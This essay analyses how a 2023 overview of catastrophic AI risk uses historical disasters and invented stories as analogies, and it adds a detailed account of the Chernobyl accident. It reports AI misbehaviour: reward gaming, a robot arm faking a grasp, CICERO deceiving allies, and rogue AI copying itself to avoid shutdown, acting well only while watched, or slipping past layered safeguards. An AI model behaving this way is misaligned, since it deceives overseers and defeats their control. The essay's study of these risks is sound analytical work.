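# Historical disaster analogies and illustrative stories in overviews of catastrophic AI risk

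## The 2023 overview and its examples

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause, or help people cause, an event that is devastating for vast numbers of people. Most of the events that writers on the subject describe have not happened, so these writers explain them using past disasters in other fields, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, and using short invented stories about the future.

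Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) used historical disaster analogies and illustrative stories throughout *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research, tries to bring more researchers into the field and campaigns for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks was its director. They published the paper in June 2023 and revised it that October.

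*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is written for "a wide audience", although its authors usually write for researchers who run experiments on AI systems. They explain in the first footnote that they chose "imagery, stories, and a simplified style" because the topic matters to everyone. In FOX6's *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* (2023), a Fox News Digital report, co-author Dan Hendrycks said the intended readers included policymakers and government leaders, along with technical experts who want the broad picture before the details. He said the existing research, which went back years, was scattered across many sources and hard for newcomers to sort through. The Center for AI Safety told subscribers "No technical background required" in a newsletter issue with the same title as the paper.

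### Four sources of risk

The paper's two main terms are catastrophic risk and the narrower existential risk, which is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the clearest example, though Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia. A man-made pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential.

They divide the dangers by where the trouble starts:

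- Malicious use, where people set out to do harm with AI. They might design a pathogen, release an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) that nobody controls, flood the public with propaganda, or entrench a dictatorship.
- The AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand over decisions to them. The authors extend this to a kind of natural selection, in which the AI systems that spread are the ones that compete best, whatever that means for people.
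- Organizational risks, meaning accidents that come from complicated technology and from the habits of the organisations that build it.
- Rogue AIs, systems that pursue aims against human interests and that people cannot steer or switch off.

The 2023 overview classifies the causes of catastrophic AI risk as intentional, environmental, accidental and internal, and predicts that they will combine. For example, a company in a hurry might save money on information security, and someone might then steal its model, which could end up with a terrorist. Hendrycks later used the same four headings in a textbook chapter, *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which again promises stories. The chapter describes rogue AI more mildly. The 2023 abstract refers to agents "far more intelligent than humans", while the textbook summary refers to systems that may outperform humans in many tasks.

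Each source of risk has its own chapter. Three chapters begin with an event: the 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway, the Challenger launch, and the 2016 release of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was writing hateful tweets within a day. The AI race chapter begins with a general comparison to the nuclear arms race. In each chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues then go through particular hazards, usually with a historical or technical example for each. They add one or two invented stories, some practical suggestions, and a "positive vision", a paragraph describing a world that has the risk under control.

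Some of the examples in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lead to recommendations. Its chapter on the AI race describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false in 1983. The chapter later recommends that a human always make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

### The historical cases

An analogy is an argument that because AI (the target) resembles a known case (the source) in some ways, it will resemble it in another. One source is the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a trillion dollars of share value vanished in minutes. They compare this with rival armies that have automated their defences, because in both cases fast machines respond to other fast machines. They infer that a military error could also grow before anyone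 had time to step in, and they call the result a flash war.

A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. The 2023 overview itself notes one: the market soon recovered from the flash crash, whereas the damage from a flash war could be catastrophic.

The table gives the main historical cases in the overview and what the authors draw from each.

| Case | Chapter | Claim it supports |
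|---|---|---|
| Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo near Cuba, 1962 | Introduction | Humanity should not have to rely on luck to survive a powerful technology |
| Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | Malicious use | Some groups want mass death, and AI could give them better means |
| Nuclear arms race | AI race | Rivals can each act rationally and together run a risk of extinction |
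| Petrov's false alarm, 1983 | AI race | Automated retaliation could turn a malfunction into nuclear war |
| Flash crash, 2010 | AI race | Errors can spread between automated systems faster than people can react |
| Ford Pinto, 1970s | AI race | A company under competitive pressure may sell a product it knows to be dangerous |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | AI race | Hurrying to match a rival leads to poor testing and training |
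| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | AI race | Cost-cutting wears down safety standards |
| Challenger, 1986 | Organizational risks | Expertise and good intentions do not prevent accidents where the schedule outranks safety |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Organizational risks | Disasters happen without outside competition, and staff need to question what they are doing |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Organizational risks | In a complex system a trivial detail can hide a serious fault |
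| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Organizational risks | Poor procedure and upkeep can let a deadly agent out of a state facility |

The 2023 overview presents the Pinto, the 737 MAX and Bhopal as industrial accidents that competitive pressure helped to cause, and Challenger, Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk as accidents that happened with little or no such pressure. Disasters can presumably happen either way. But the list doesn't show how much competition matters, because it can include any accident, whether or not competition contributed.

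Most of the cases are also much smaller than the events the paper is about. Hendrycks and colleagues report 13 deaths in the Tokyo attack, at least 66 at Sverdlovsk and 346 in the two 737 MAX crashes. Bhopal was far worse, with thousands dead and up to half a million injured. The two cases that put civilisation at stake, the submarine and Petrov's alarm, did not lead to nuclear war.

The overview also uses shorter examples, citing lead, asbestos, tobacco and thalidomide as products whose dangers took years to emerge, to support slow rollouts. Two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, they thought it was fifty years away, and the overview uses this to argue that AI may also reach milestones sooner than its makers expect.

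*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also discusses successful high reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. Its examples include aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear reactors. The Center for AI Safety went further in its newsletter and recommended "airports, space agencies, and nuclear power plants" as models for AI developers. Spaceflight and nuclear power therefore serve as both warnings and models. These uses are compatible because some reactors have had better operators than others, but comparing AI to nuclear power is of very little use unless the comparison specifies a plant.

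Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge several differences between these industries and AI. AI developers lack the well-established theory that reactor engineers work from. Anyone who obtains an AI system can copy it. Unlike oil spills and nuclear contamination, a rogue AI might resist the people trying to deal with it. All of these differences make AI look more dangerous. The overview gives less space to differences that might make it look safer, such as how quickly a developer can correct or withdraw software that it still controls.

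### The five stories

An illustrative story is a short invented account of how a catastrophe might unfold, which its author offers as an aid to understanding and not as a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues say that theirs are there to "help readers conceptualize the various processes and dynamics discussed in each section". There are five:

- "Bioterrorism", in the chapter on malicious use
- "Automated Warfare", in the chapter on the AI race
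- "Autonomous Economy", also in the chapter on the AI race
- "Weak Safety Culture", in the chapter on organizational risks
- "Treacherous Turn", in the chapter on rogue AIs

Each story is three to six paragraphs long, and none names a real company or country or gives a date. The vagueness in "Bioterrorism" is partly deliberate. The authors say they left it "somewhat vague" to avoid giving anyone ideas. A historian of the Tokyo attack would not face this restriction to the same degree.

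The chapter on malicious use discusses propaganda and permanent concentration of power at length, but none of the stories illustrates either.

### An uneven spread

Of the twelve cases in the table, six belong to the chapter on the AI race, four to organizational risks, one to malicious use, and none to rogue AIs.

The chapter on organizational risks argues that accidents are hard to avoid and that an organization's culture affects how bad they get. It supports these claims mainly with accidents involving nuclear reactors, a space shuttle and an anthrax laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues also include some evidence from AI. Researchers at OpenAI once flipped the sign of a reward by mistake, and overnight a system meant to write uplifting text learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Amateurs also learned to beat a superhuman Go program through a flaw that nobody had noticed.

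*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that malicious actors, competitive pressure and organisational failure accompany many high-risk technologies, but that a technology pursuing its own goals is unique to AI. Its chapter on rogue AIs therefore has no comparable historical disaster to draw on. The chapter describes its subject as "more speculative technical mechanisms", and most of its evidence comes from small incidents. In 2016 researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, and it circled three targets for points and never finished the race. Another system, trained to grasp a ball with a robot arm, put the hand between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, misled its supposed allies.

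Unlike the shuttle and reactor disasters, these are observations of real AI systems, and they show systems scoring well in ways their makers did not intend. A system that overpowers its makers would still be a large step beyond them. To argue that this could happen, Hendrycks and colleagues use general reasoning about why power and deception are useful for almost any goal, some human parallels, and the story "Treacherous Turn". The best parallel is Volkswagen, which wrote engine software that lowered emissions only under test conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI might likewise behave well only while being watched.

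The danger most specific to AI has the least historical evidence behind it. The paper discusses it last, after three chapters that describe many real deaths, and some readers may take it just as seriously without noticing that the kind of evidence has changed.

### Four jobs an example can do

An example can hold the reader's attention, explain a mechanism, prove that something is possible, or support a claim about how probable it is. These purposes require different factual support, so it helps to ask which one an example serves.

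Some details in the overview are clearly there to get readers' attention. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that one of the Challenger crew was a schoolteacher, chosen from more than 10,000 applicants, and that millions of schoolchildren were watching. They also mention that the temperature inside the submarine reached 140°F. None of this bears on AI, or on why the shuttle failed. Including such details is reasonable given the intended readership, as long as nobody treats them as evidence.

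An example can explain a mechanism without being true. Hendrycks and colleagues first used Soviet nail factories to introduce proxy gaming, where a system does well on a measurable stand-in for the goal but misses the goal itself. When judged on the number of nails, the factories made tiny useless ones; when judged on weight, they made giant useless ones. FOX6 retold this story in June 2023. The revised paper replaces it with one about colonial Hanoi in 1902, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails and residents cut off the tails and let the rats live. The change did not weaken the explanation, and an invented factory would have worked nearly as well. Hendrycks and colleagues claim this explanatory role for their stories when they write of helping readers "conceptualize".

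Some of the numbers in the 2023 overview are also illustrative and are not estimates. In its chapter on the AI race, hypothetical military leaders accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The figures show how a choice that looks sensible to each side can endanger everyone.

An example used to prove that something is possible must meet a stricter standard, because the event has to have happened roughly as the author describes it. Aum Shinrikyo did attack the Tokyo subway, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that its motive was to bring about the end of the world. One such group is enough to refute the claim that no organised group would want that. The attack does not show that AI would have made the cult more deadly. For that, they cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity,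 and within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. These were designs, and someone would still have had to make and spread the substances. A story can connect such steps and let a reader check whether they fit together, but it is not evidence that any of them has happened.

Claims about probability need the most evidence, because estimating how often something happens requires cases where it did not happen, and a collection of disasters leaves those out. This is not a problem for much of the paper, since Hendrycks and colleagues say they are asking "what could go wrong?" and warn that some of their catastrophes are likelier than others and some are mutually exclusive. But they also make claims about likelihood. They call accidents "inevitable" and name a failure to stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They credit luck more than wisdom with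 saving the world from nuclear war, and quote President Kennedy's reported odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis, "somewhere between one out of three and even". In an appendix, they write that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is too high for rapid development to be prudent. They suggest under 0.001 percent per century as an example of a negligible level, but do not estimate the current chance.

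## What a past disaster can prove about AI

Writers who use Challenger or Chernobyl to warn about AI usually make an argument of the same form. The past disaster had features A, B and C, and outcome D. AI also has A, B and C. Therefore D is likely for AI, or at least possible. The conclusion can be false even when every premise is true, so the argument should be judged by how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

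A past disaster sometimes proves very little about AI. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, that several have moons, and that they all turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think living creatures inhabited them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected this argument because people knew so little about the planets, while the logician Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because its conclusion was so modest. Reid's similarities were real, but he had no reason to think that moons or rotation produce life, so more similarities of that sort would not have strengthened his argument.

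### What makes an analogy strong

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed conditions that deal with this problem. One is that the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome in the source. Another is that the target must not lack anything essential to how the source works. For instance, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

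Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, later loosened these conditions. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome, but the connection can be causal, statistical or mathematical. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning shows why the looser version is better. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal.

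Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones, so each argument depends on facts about its own subject. Counting similarities or differences is therefore unhelpful. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding between different elements. The elements themselves don't have to be alike, so "A space shuttle is nothing like a chatbot" is a poor objection.

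*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of arguing that governments should regulate AI because it might do more harm than good, like cigarettes, which they already regulate. The argument requires AI to share the features of cigarettes that lead governments to regulate them. The comparison is weak if the reason is addiction and cancer, but much better if the reason is that smoke harms people who never agreed to the risk.

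### One sentence from the 2023 overview

In their summary, Hendrycks and colleagues name Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger as organizational accidents. Similarly, they write, "the organizations developing and deploying advanced AIs could suffer catastrophic accidents", particularly if they lack a strong safety culture. A strong safety culture means shared habits that treat safety as a goal rather than a constraint.

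Hesse set out analogies in two columns, with the source on one side and the target on the other. For Challenger, the argument looks roughly like this:

| Challenger | An AI developer |
|---|---|
| Staff had evidence of a dangerous fault | Staff may have evidence of a dangerous fault |
| Managers put the pace of launches ahead of safety | Managers may put a release date ahead of safety |
| NASA launched anyway | The company may release the system anyway |
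| The fault destroyed a vehicle full of fuel with seven people aboard | Unknown |

The first three rows are about how organisations behave under pressure, and none of them depends on rockets. On these rows the analogy does fairly well on Hesse's and Bartha's tests, because people in an AI company can ignore a warning for the same reasons as people at NASA.

The last row is different because the severity of the harm depended on the technology. The Challenger crew died because of a physical failure in a vehicle carrying a huge amount of fuel, and Chernobyl was so harmful because of the radioactive material in the reactor. A payroll software company with an equally bad safety culture would mostly produce wrong payslips. So Challenger supports the claim that AI developers will sometimes release systems despite warnings, but the claim that the results could be catastrophic needs separate evidence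 about what AI systems can do. Hendrycks and colleagues offer some elsewhere, for example when they discuss AI that helps people design pathogens.

People are presumably more likely to have accidents with equipment they don't understand, so AI's lack of a well-established theory doesn't weaken the argument from past disasters. But that lack has no bearing on how much damage an accident would do.

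The phrase about safety culture implies that organisations with a weak safety culture have more catastrophic accidents than those with a strong one. That is plausible, but three disasters can't establish it.

### Selection on the outcome

Suppose that 80% of disasters happened to projects under schedule pressure. To judge whether schedule pressure predicts disaster, we also need to know what share of safe projects were under pressure. If it was also 80%, we can't use schedule pressure to predict which projects will end in disaster. If it was only 40%, learning that a project is under pressure should double our estimate of its odds of disaster.

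The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds of disaster = old odds × (share of disasters with pressure ÷ share of safe projects with pressure)

In the first case the fraction is 80 ÷ 80, or 1, so the odds stay the same. In the second it is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, so the odds double. For example, suppose 10 out of 1,000 projects end in disaster.

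| Safe projects under pressure | Projects under pressure | Chance of disaster | Projects not under pressure | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 disasters, 792 safe | 1.0% | 2 disasters, 198 safe | 1.0% |
| 40% | 8 disasters, 396 safe | 2.0% | 2 disasters, 594 safe | 0.3% |

The ten disasters are the same in both rows, so someone who studied only those ten could not tell which row described the real world. This is the problem with selection on the outcome, which means drawing conclusions about causes from disasters alone.

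Collecting more disasters doesn't solve this problem. A hundred disasters would only give a better estimate of the 80%, and the share of safe projects under pressure would still be unknown. The 2023 overview's long list of accidents therefore can't supply that share, even though several analogies for the same conclusion make an argument stronger under a common textbook guideline listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

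The 80% may also be too high. After a disaster, investigators read old memos and interview staff, and they often find worrying habits. Few people look that hard at a launch that went well. Ignoring safe cases can also hide a real cause, as it did with the data on Challenger's rubber seals.

Even reliable figures for safe projects would leave some doubt about the role of pressure. In the 40% case, pressure might be associated with disaster only because the most ambitious projects are both rushed and dangerous. Also, 98% of the projects under pressure still ended safely.

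A single disaster can still reveal a cause. An air crash investigator can show that a cracked part brought down a plane without surveying all the planes that landed. But this explains only one crash, not how often planes with cracked parts crash. With AI, people usually want to know how often a given flaw would lead to disaster.

Hendrycks and colleagues use examples of safe organisations, such as aircraft carriers, to recommend good habits. They don't compare how common the supposed causes of disaster are in safe and unsafe organisations, so their examples can't show how much any one cause raises the risk.

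### Why one case can still be enough

An existence proof needs only one case to show that something can happen, so it doesn't matter if that case was selected for its outcome. The Challenger disaster disproves the claim that an organisation with excellent engineers and good intentions cannot have a fatal accident, however many other launches were safe. Hendrycks and colleagues make a good argument of this kind when they call the disaster a "chilling reminder" that accidents happen despite expertise.

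Challenger proves this only about NASA. Extending it to AI means assuming that AI companies have no protection that NASA lacked. That seems safe to assume if the protection is expertise or good intentions. But Challenger doesn't prove that an AI accident could kill millions, because it didn't involve AI and it killed seven people.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between two meanings of "plausible". It can mean that a claim has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves investigation. Many good analogies show only that a claim is plausible in the second sense. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the compound might also relieve pain. The analogy was a good reason to test that guess, and tests on animals and then people confirmed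 it.

Nobody can run the equivalent test for an AI catastrophe, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to one, for example by checking whether employees feel free to report problems or whether a system behaves differently when it is being watched. A historical analogy can help them choose which steps to test.

Bayes' theorem gives another reason to be careful about treating analogies as evidence of probability. Under the theorem, people should change their estimates when they learn something new, but most of the facts in an analogy are already familiar. A policymaker who knew all about Challenger in 2022 gained no new evidence by reading about it in 2023. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that analogies can help people choose a starting probability for a hypothesis they haven't considered before. This may best describe what the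 overview's cases do for its readers, many of whom had presumably never thought about AI accidents. That role is modest, though, and the theorem gives no rule for how high the starting probability should be.

### Barnett's case against analogies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argued that readers constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and that writers often intend them as arguments. Barnett listed ten examples from well-known people, including comparisons of AI to a superior alien species, an octopus that doesn't exist yet, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. Barnett did not think these were always bad, and accepted that an analogy can explain a concept or create a mental picture. But Barnett objected that such comparisons leave people with a detailed picture of how future AI will behave, as though it were based on a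 credible model, when often no such model exists.

Barnett's main complaint was about how analogies are selected. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when young but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee over a golden retriever, which people also raise but which suggests the opposite conclusion. The chimpanzee analogy shows that it is logically possible for a friendly-seeming AI to turn out dangerous, but it gives no reason to think this is more likely than the alternative.

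Barnett made the same point about a popular comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, yet having as many as possible did not become humans' main goal. Some writers infer that an AI might likewise fail to adopt the goal its developers trained it for. Barnett asked why they didn't compare training to how one person learns over a lifetime. He also noticed that people who worry about AI are quick to reject analogies they dislike, such as "AI is like Google Maps", and wanted them to be equally strict with their own.

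Barnett proposed a demanding standard for analogies that serve as evidence. Writers should look for every relevant example in a reference class (a set of comparable cases) and work out the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in that set. This would correct for selection on the outcome. Freitas Groff (2023) attempted something similar in *AI Reference Classes*, collecting sets of past events that might be comparable to extinction or takeover by superhuman AI and using them to set a starting probability. He did not recommend treating the results as final. The method requires someone to decide which events are comparable, and people can reasonably disagree a great deal about that when the event is unprecedented.

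Barnett's criticism applies only partly to the 2023 overview. Most of his examples compare AI's mind or nature to something else, and several of those comparisons are to imaginary things. Challenger and Chernobyl are real events that were investigated at length, and Hendrycks and colleagues use them mainly to discuss organisations, which AI companies are. But someone who has just read about an exploding reactor may still imagine that an AI catastrophe would happen suddenly, in one place, and in a way that everyone would notice. The overview describes quite different possibilities, including a gradual loss of control over many years.

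### The replies to Barnett

In a comment on the post, Chris Leong argued that most people need something concrete to hold on to, and that people worried about AI would lose the public argument if they gave up analogies. This is a good reason to use analogies in a paper for a general audience, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, since an inaccurate analogy can be just as persuasive.

Leong more usefully suggested pairing analogies. A writer would give the comparison they favour, then a plausible rival, and explain why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. The overview might, for example, discuss Challenger alongside a rushed engineering project that went well. This would be longer and probably less gripping, but readers could see what they had to decide.

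He also defended the chimpanzee analogy. Many people assume that an AI will become moral if its developers treat it as good parents treat a child, and the chimpanzee example shows that good treatment doesn't always have that effect. If that is the only point, it hardly matters that AI systems are unlike chimpanzees in most other ways, because an analogy has to be accurate only in the respects that the argument uses. Barnett had already accepted part of this, and replied that he saw no strong evidence that AI's friendly appearance was deceptive.

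David Manheim replied that Barnett was using analogies too. Barnett had described his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", with AI systems "born directly into our society" and working alongside people. Manheim thought that calling this straightforward hid the reasoning behind it, and that it amounted to "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". When an analogy is open, readers can at least see the comparison and attack it. Barnett had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument, so he wasn't contradicting himself. But it does show how difficult it is to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself, as he wanted writers to do. For systems that don't exist yet, those arguments also depend on judgements about which present facts will carry over.

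### A system that resists containment

Hendrycks and colleagues concede the most important difference between past disasters and a rogue AI, which is that the AI would be "actively adversarial", while spills and contamination don't resist a clean-up. A rogue AI might, for example, copy itself in case people shut it down.

A difference between two cases usually weakens the analogy between them, but its effect on the conclusion depends on whether it makes the outcome more or less likely. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is now but probably a better place for life.

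An AI's ability to resist makes little difference to the claim that AI companies could have accidents, because managers can ignore warnings whether or not the system they are building has goals. But it makes past disasters an overly reassuring guide to whether people could contain the damage. Firefighters at Chernobyl did not face a reactor that was planning against them, so the success of past clean-ups doesn't show that a clean-up after a rogue AI would succeed.

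The disasters provide no evidence that a rogue AI will ever exist, because no reactor or shuttle has ever had goals. Having goals would make a rogue AI more dangerous if one arose, but it also means that we can't use industrial history to estimate how likely one is to arise. These two effects are easy to confuse, and a reader might conclude that a rogue AI is like Chernobyl but worse, and so at least as well established.

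An adversary also weakens some of the remedies that writers take from industry. The overview recommends several layers of protection, so that each can catch what the others miss. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same failure only once in a thousand times. But an AI that had learned what the safeguards look for might choose actions that get past all of them. If every action that got past the first safeguard also got past the others, the three together would miss one in ten, and they could miss more if the AI improved with practice. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending that developers think like attackers, as computer security experts do. Computer security is a better source than nuclear power for this part of the problem, because its defenders have always had opponents who adapt.

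### "AI is different"

The opposite objection is that people who worry about AI dismiss historical precedents too easily. In *But AI is Different*, the pseudonymous writer AgentMa (2026) discusses the argument that people can control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The usual answer is that enslaved people had limited power and broadly human goals, while a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have neither. AgentMa complains that someone can answer any precedent this way, by imagining a future system powerful enough to make it irrelevant, so no evidence could ever count against the claim that AI is different.

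AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system deserve even less confidence. The warning is fair, but it also applies to disaster analogies, which depend on knowing what caused the disaster.

The objection is especially awkward for writers who cite frightening precedents but reject comforting ones. Hendrycks and colleagues treat Chernobyl as a precedent for AI accidents and describe rogue AI as a risk unique to AI. Those positions are consistent, because a technology can resemble nuclear power in some ways and differ in others. It would be inconsistent to accept space shuttle disasters as precedents and then dismiss commercial aviation's good safety record merely because AI is different.

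A claimed difference between AI and a past disaster should meet the same standard as a claimed similarity. It should affect how the outcome comes about, and there should be some evidence for it. "AI will be so intelligent that no precedent applies" doesn't meet this standard. "This system can copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control" is a much better claim, because researchers can check it.

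It also helps to split the dispute into parts, because they need different evidence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to an article by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues separately against six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without also giving them the right goals. A person could accept some of these theses and reject others. The history of electricity, for example, might be a good guide to how quickly companies will adopt AI but useless for predicting whether anyone can control it.

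## Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and whether accidents are inevitable

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. Hendrycks and colleagues use the accident to show that catastrophes can happen "in the absence of external pressures", and write that an ill-prepared night crew "mishandled" the test. The Soviet government gave a similar explanation in 1986, but investigators later put much more of the blame on the reactor's designers.

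The main source for the later view is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote it to update their 1986 report, INSAG-1. They published two Soviet investigations with it, including one from 1991 by a commission led by N. A. Shteynberg.

### How the reactor exploded

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, releasing more neutrons. Reactivity measures whether the reaction is growing, and is positive when power is rising and negative when power is falling. Operators lower reactivity by pushing control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core.

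Chernobyl used a Soviet type of reactor called the RBMK, in which graphite slowed the neutrons and boiling water carried heat away from the fuel. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so more steam could mean more power, which made still more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and a reactor in which they raise reactivity has a positive void coefficient.

This effect depended on the state of the core. With fresh fuel and extra absorbers, losing all the water would have lowered reactivity. As the fuel burned up and staff removed the absorbers, the effect reversed. In normal operation, losing the water would have raised reactivity by four to five times the delayed neutron fraction, which is the small share of neutrons that appear seconds late. A reactor that depends on those late neutrons changes slowly enough for people to control. Once reactivity exceeds that fraction, power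 can multiply within a second.

The test concerned how to power the cooling pumps if the plant lost its electricity supply. The designers wanted to use the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while without steam. Staff should have tested this before unit 4 opened in December 1983, but they did not. In 1982 they had tried it on unit 3 and found that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. They tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985.

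At 01:06 on 25 April 1986 the operators began to reduce power, and by 03:47 the reactor was at about half. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The Kiev grid controller then asked for a postponement, and the plant kept generating electricity. The operators did not resume the reduction until 23:10, so the test moved from the afternoon to the middle of the night.

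The operators planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat. At 00:28, while they were switching between two automatic control systems, power fell to about 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear. Xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in a reactor after a drop in power, and it made the power hard to raise again. The operators pulled out almost all the control rods to compensate. By 01:03 they had reached 200 megawatts, and they decided to go ahead at that level.

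The "operating reactivity margin" is roughly the amount of absorber still in the core, measured in control rods. The operating rules required the operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods, and it was now about eight. They probably did not know this, because the equipment that calculated the margin was some 50 metres from the control desk, needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result and had become unreliable. Engineers calculated the figure of eight at another power station after the accident.

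At 01:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps slowed with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent. The Shteynberg commission found no rise in power during this time. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the commission could not establish why.

The button sent the rods down into the core. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully out there were 1.25 metres of water under the graphite. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there went up at first. Engineers call this a positive scram (a scram is an emergency shutdown). It might have mattered little with a few rods, but nearly all of them were moving down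 from the top together, and they took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Three seconds after the engineer pressed the button, alarms showed power rising fast. The heat made steam, which raised reactivity further, and fuel channels burst. The reactor's enclosure could withstand two burst channels at once, but more than two burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore open the remaining channels. In the computer model the commission trusted most, power reached either 31 or 64 times its starting level after about 6.5 seconds, depending on small differences in how the core was producing power beforehand.

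### From the operators to the designers

In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the Chernobyl accident came from an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the plant's staff. The IAEA's advisers then worked with these experts on an agreed report, the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986). The advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop others. By 1992 they had revised several of the accusations against the operators.

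| What the advisers believed in 1986 | What they concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| An operator's error made the power collapse at 00:28 | There may have been no error, and the cause is unknown |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it and did; it did not affect the accident |
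| The operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| The operators left too few rods in the core | They did, but nobody had told them that this could make the shutdown system dangerous |

The last row matters most. The operators thought of the margin as a tool for keeping power even across the core, but the designers had reason to know that it also determined whether the emergency system would work.

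Engineers had discovered the positive scram in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told the other RBMK plants that it intended to let operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods, and promised to correct the design. It did neither before the accident. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had also revealed weaknesses in the same type of reactor, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it.

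Some Soviet experts understood the problem almost immediately. V. P. Volkov, who led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, wrote to the institute's director on 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, and blamed the design of the core and rods. Eight days later he wrote to the country's leaders. In June a government science council under the same director nevertheless attributed the accident entirely to staff errors, and the Soviet experts took that version to Vienna. In 1987 Volkov wrote that "an accident such as that at Chernobyl was inevitable". He meant that this particular reactor had faults which its designers had misunderstood and its operators could not reliably make up for. This is a much narrower claim than that accidents in complex systems are always inevitable.

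The advisers still faulted the operators, especially for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach 700 megawatts, even though they knew the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. The operators had also run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for about six hours on the morning of 25 April. So "mishandled" fairly describes what the night crew did, but it leaves out the main reason their mistakes were so destructive.

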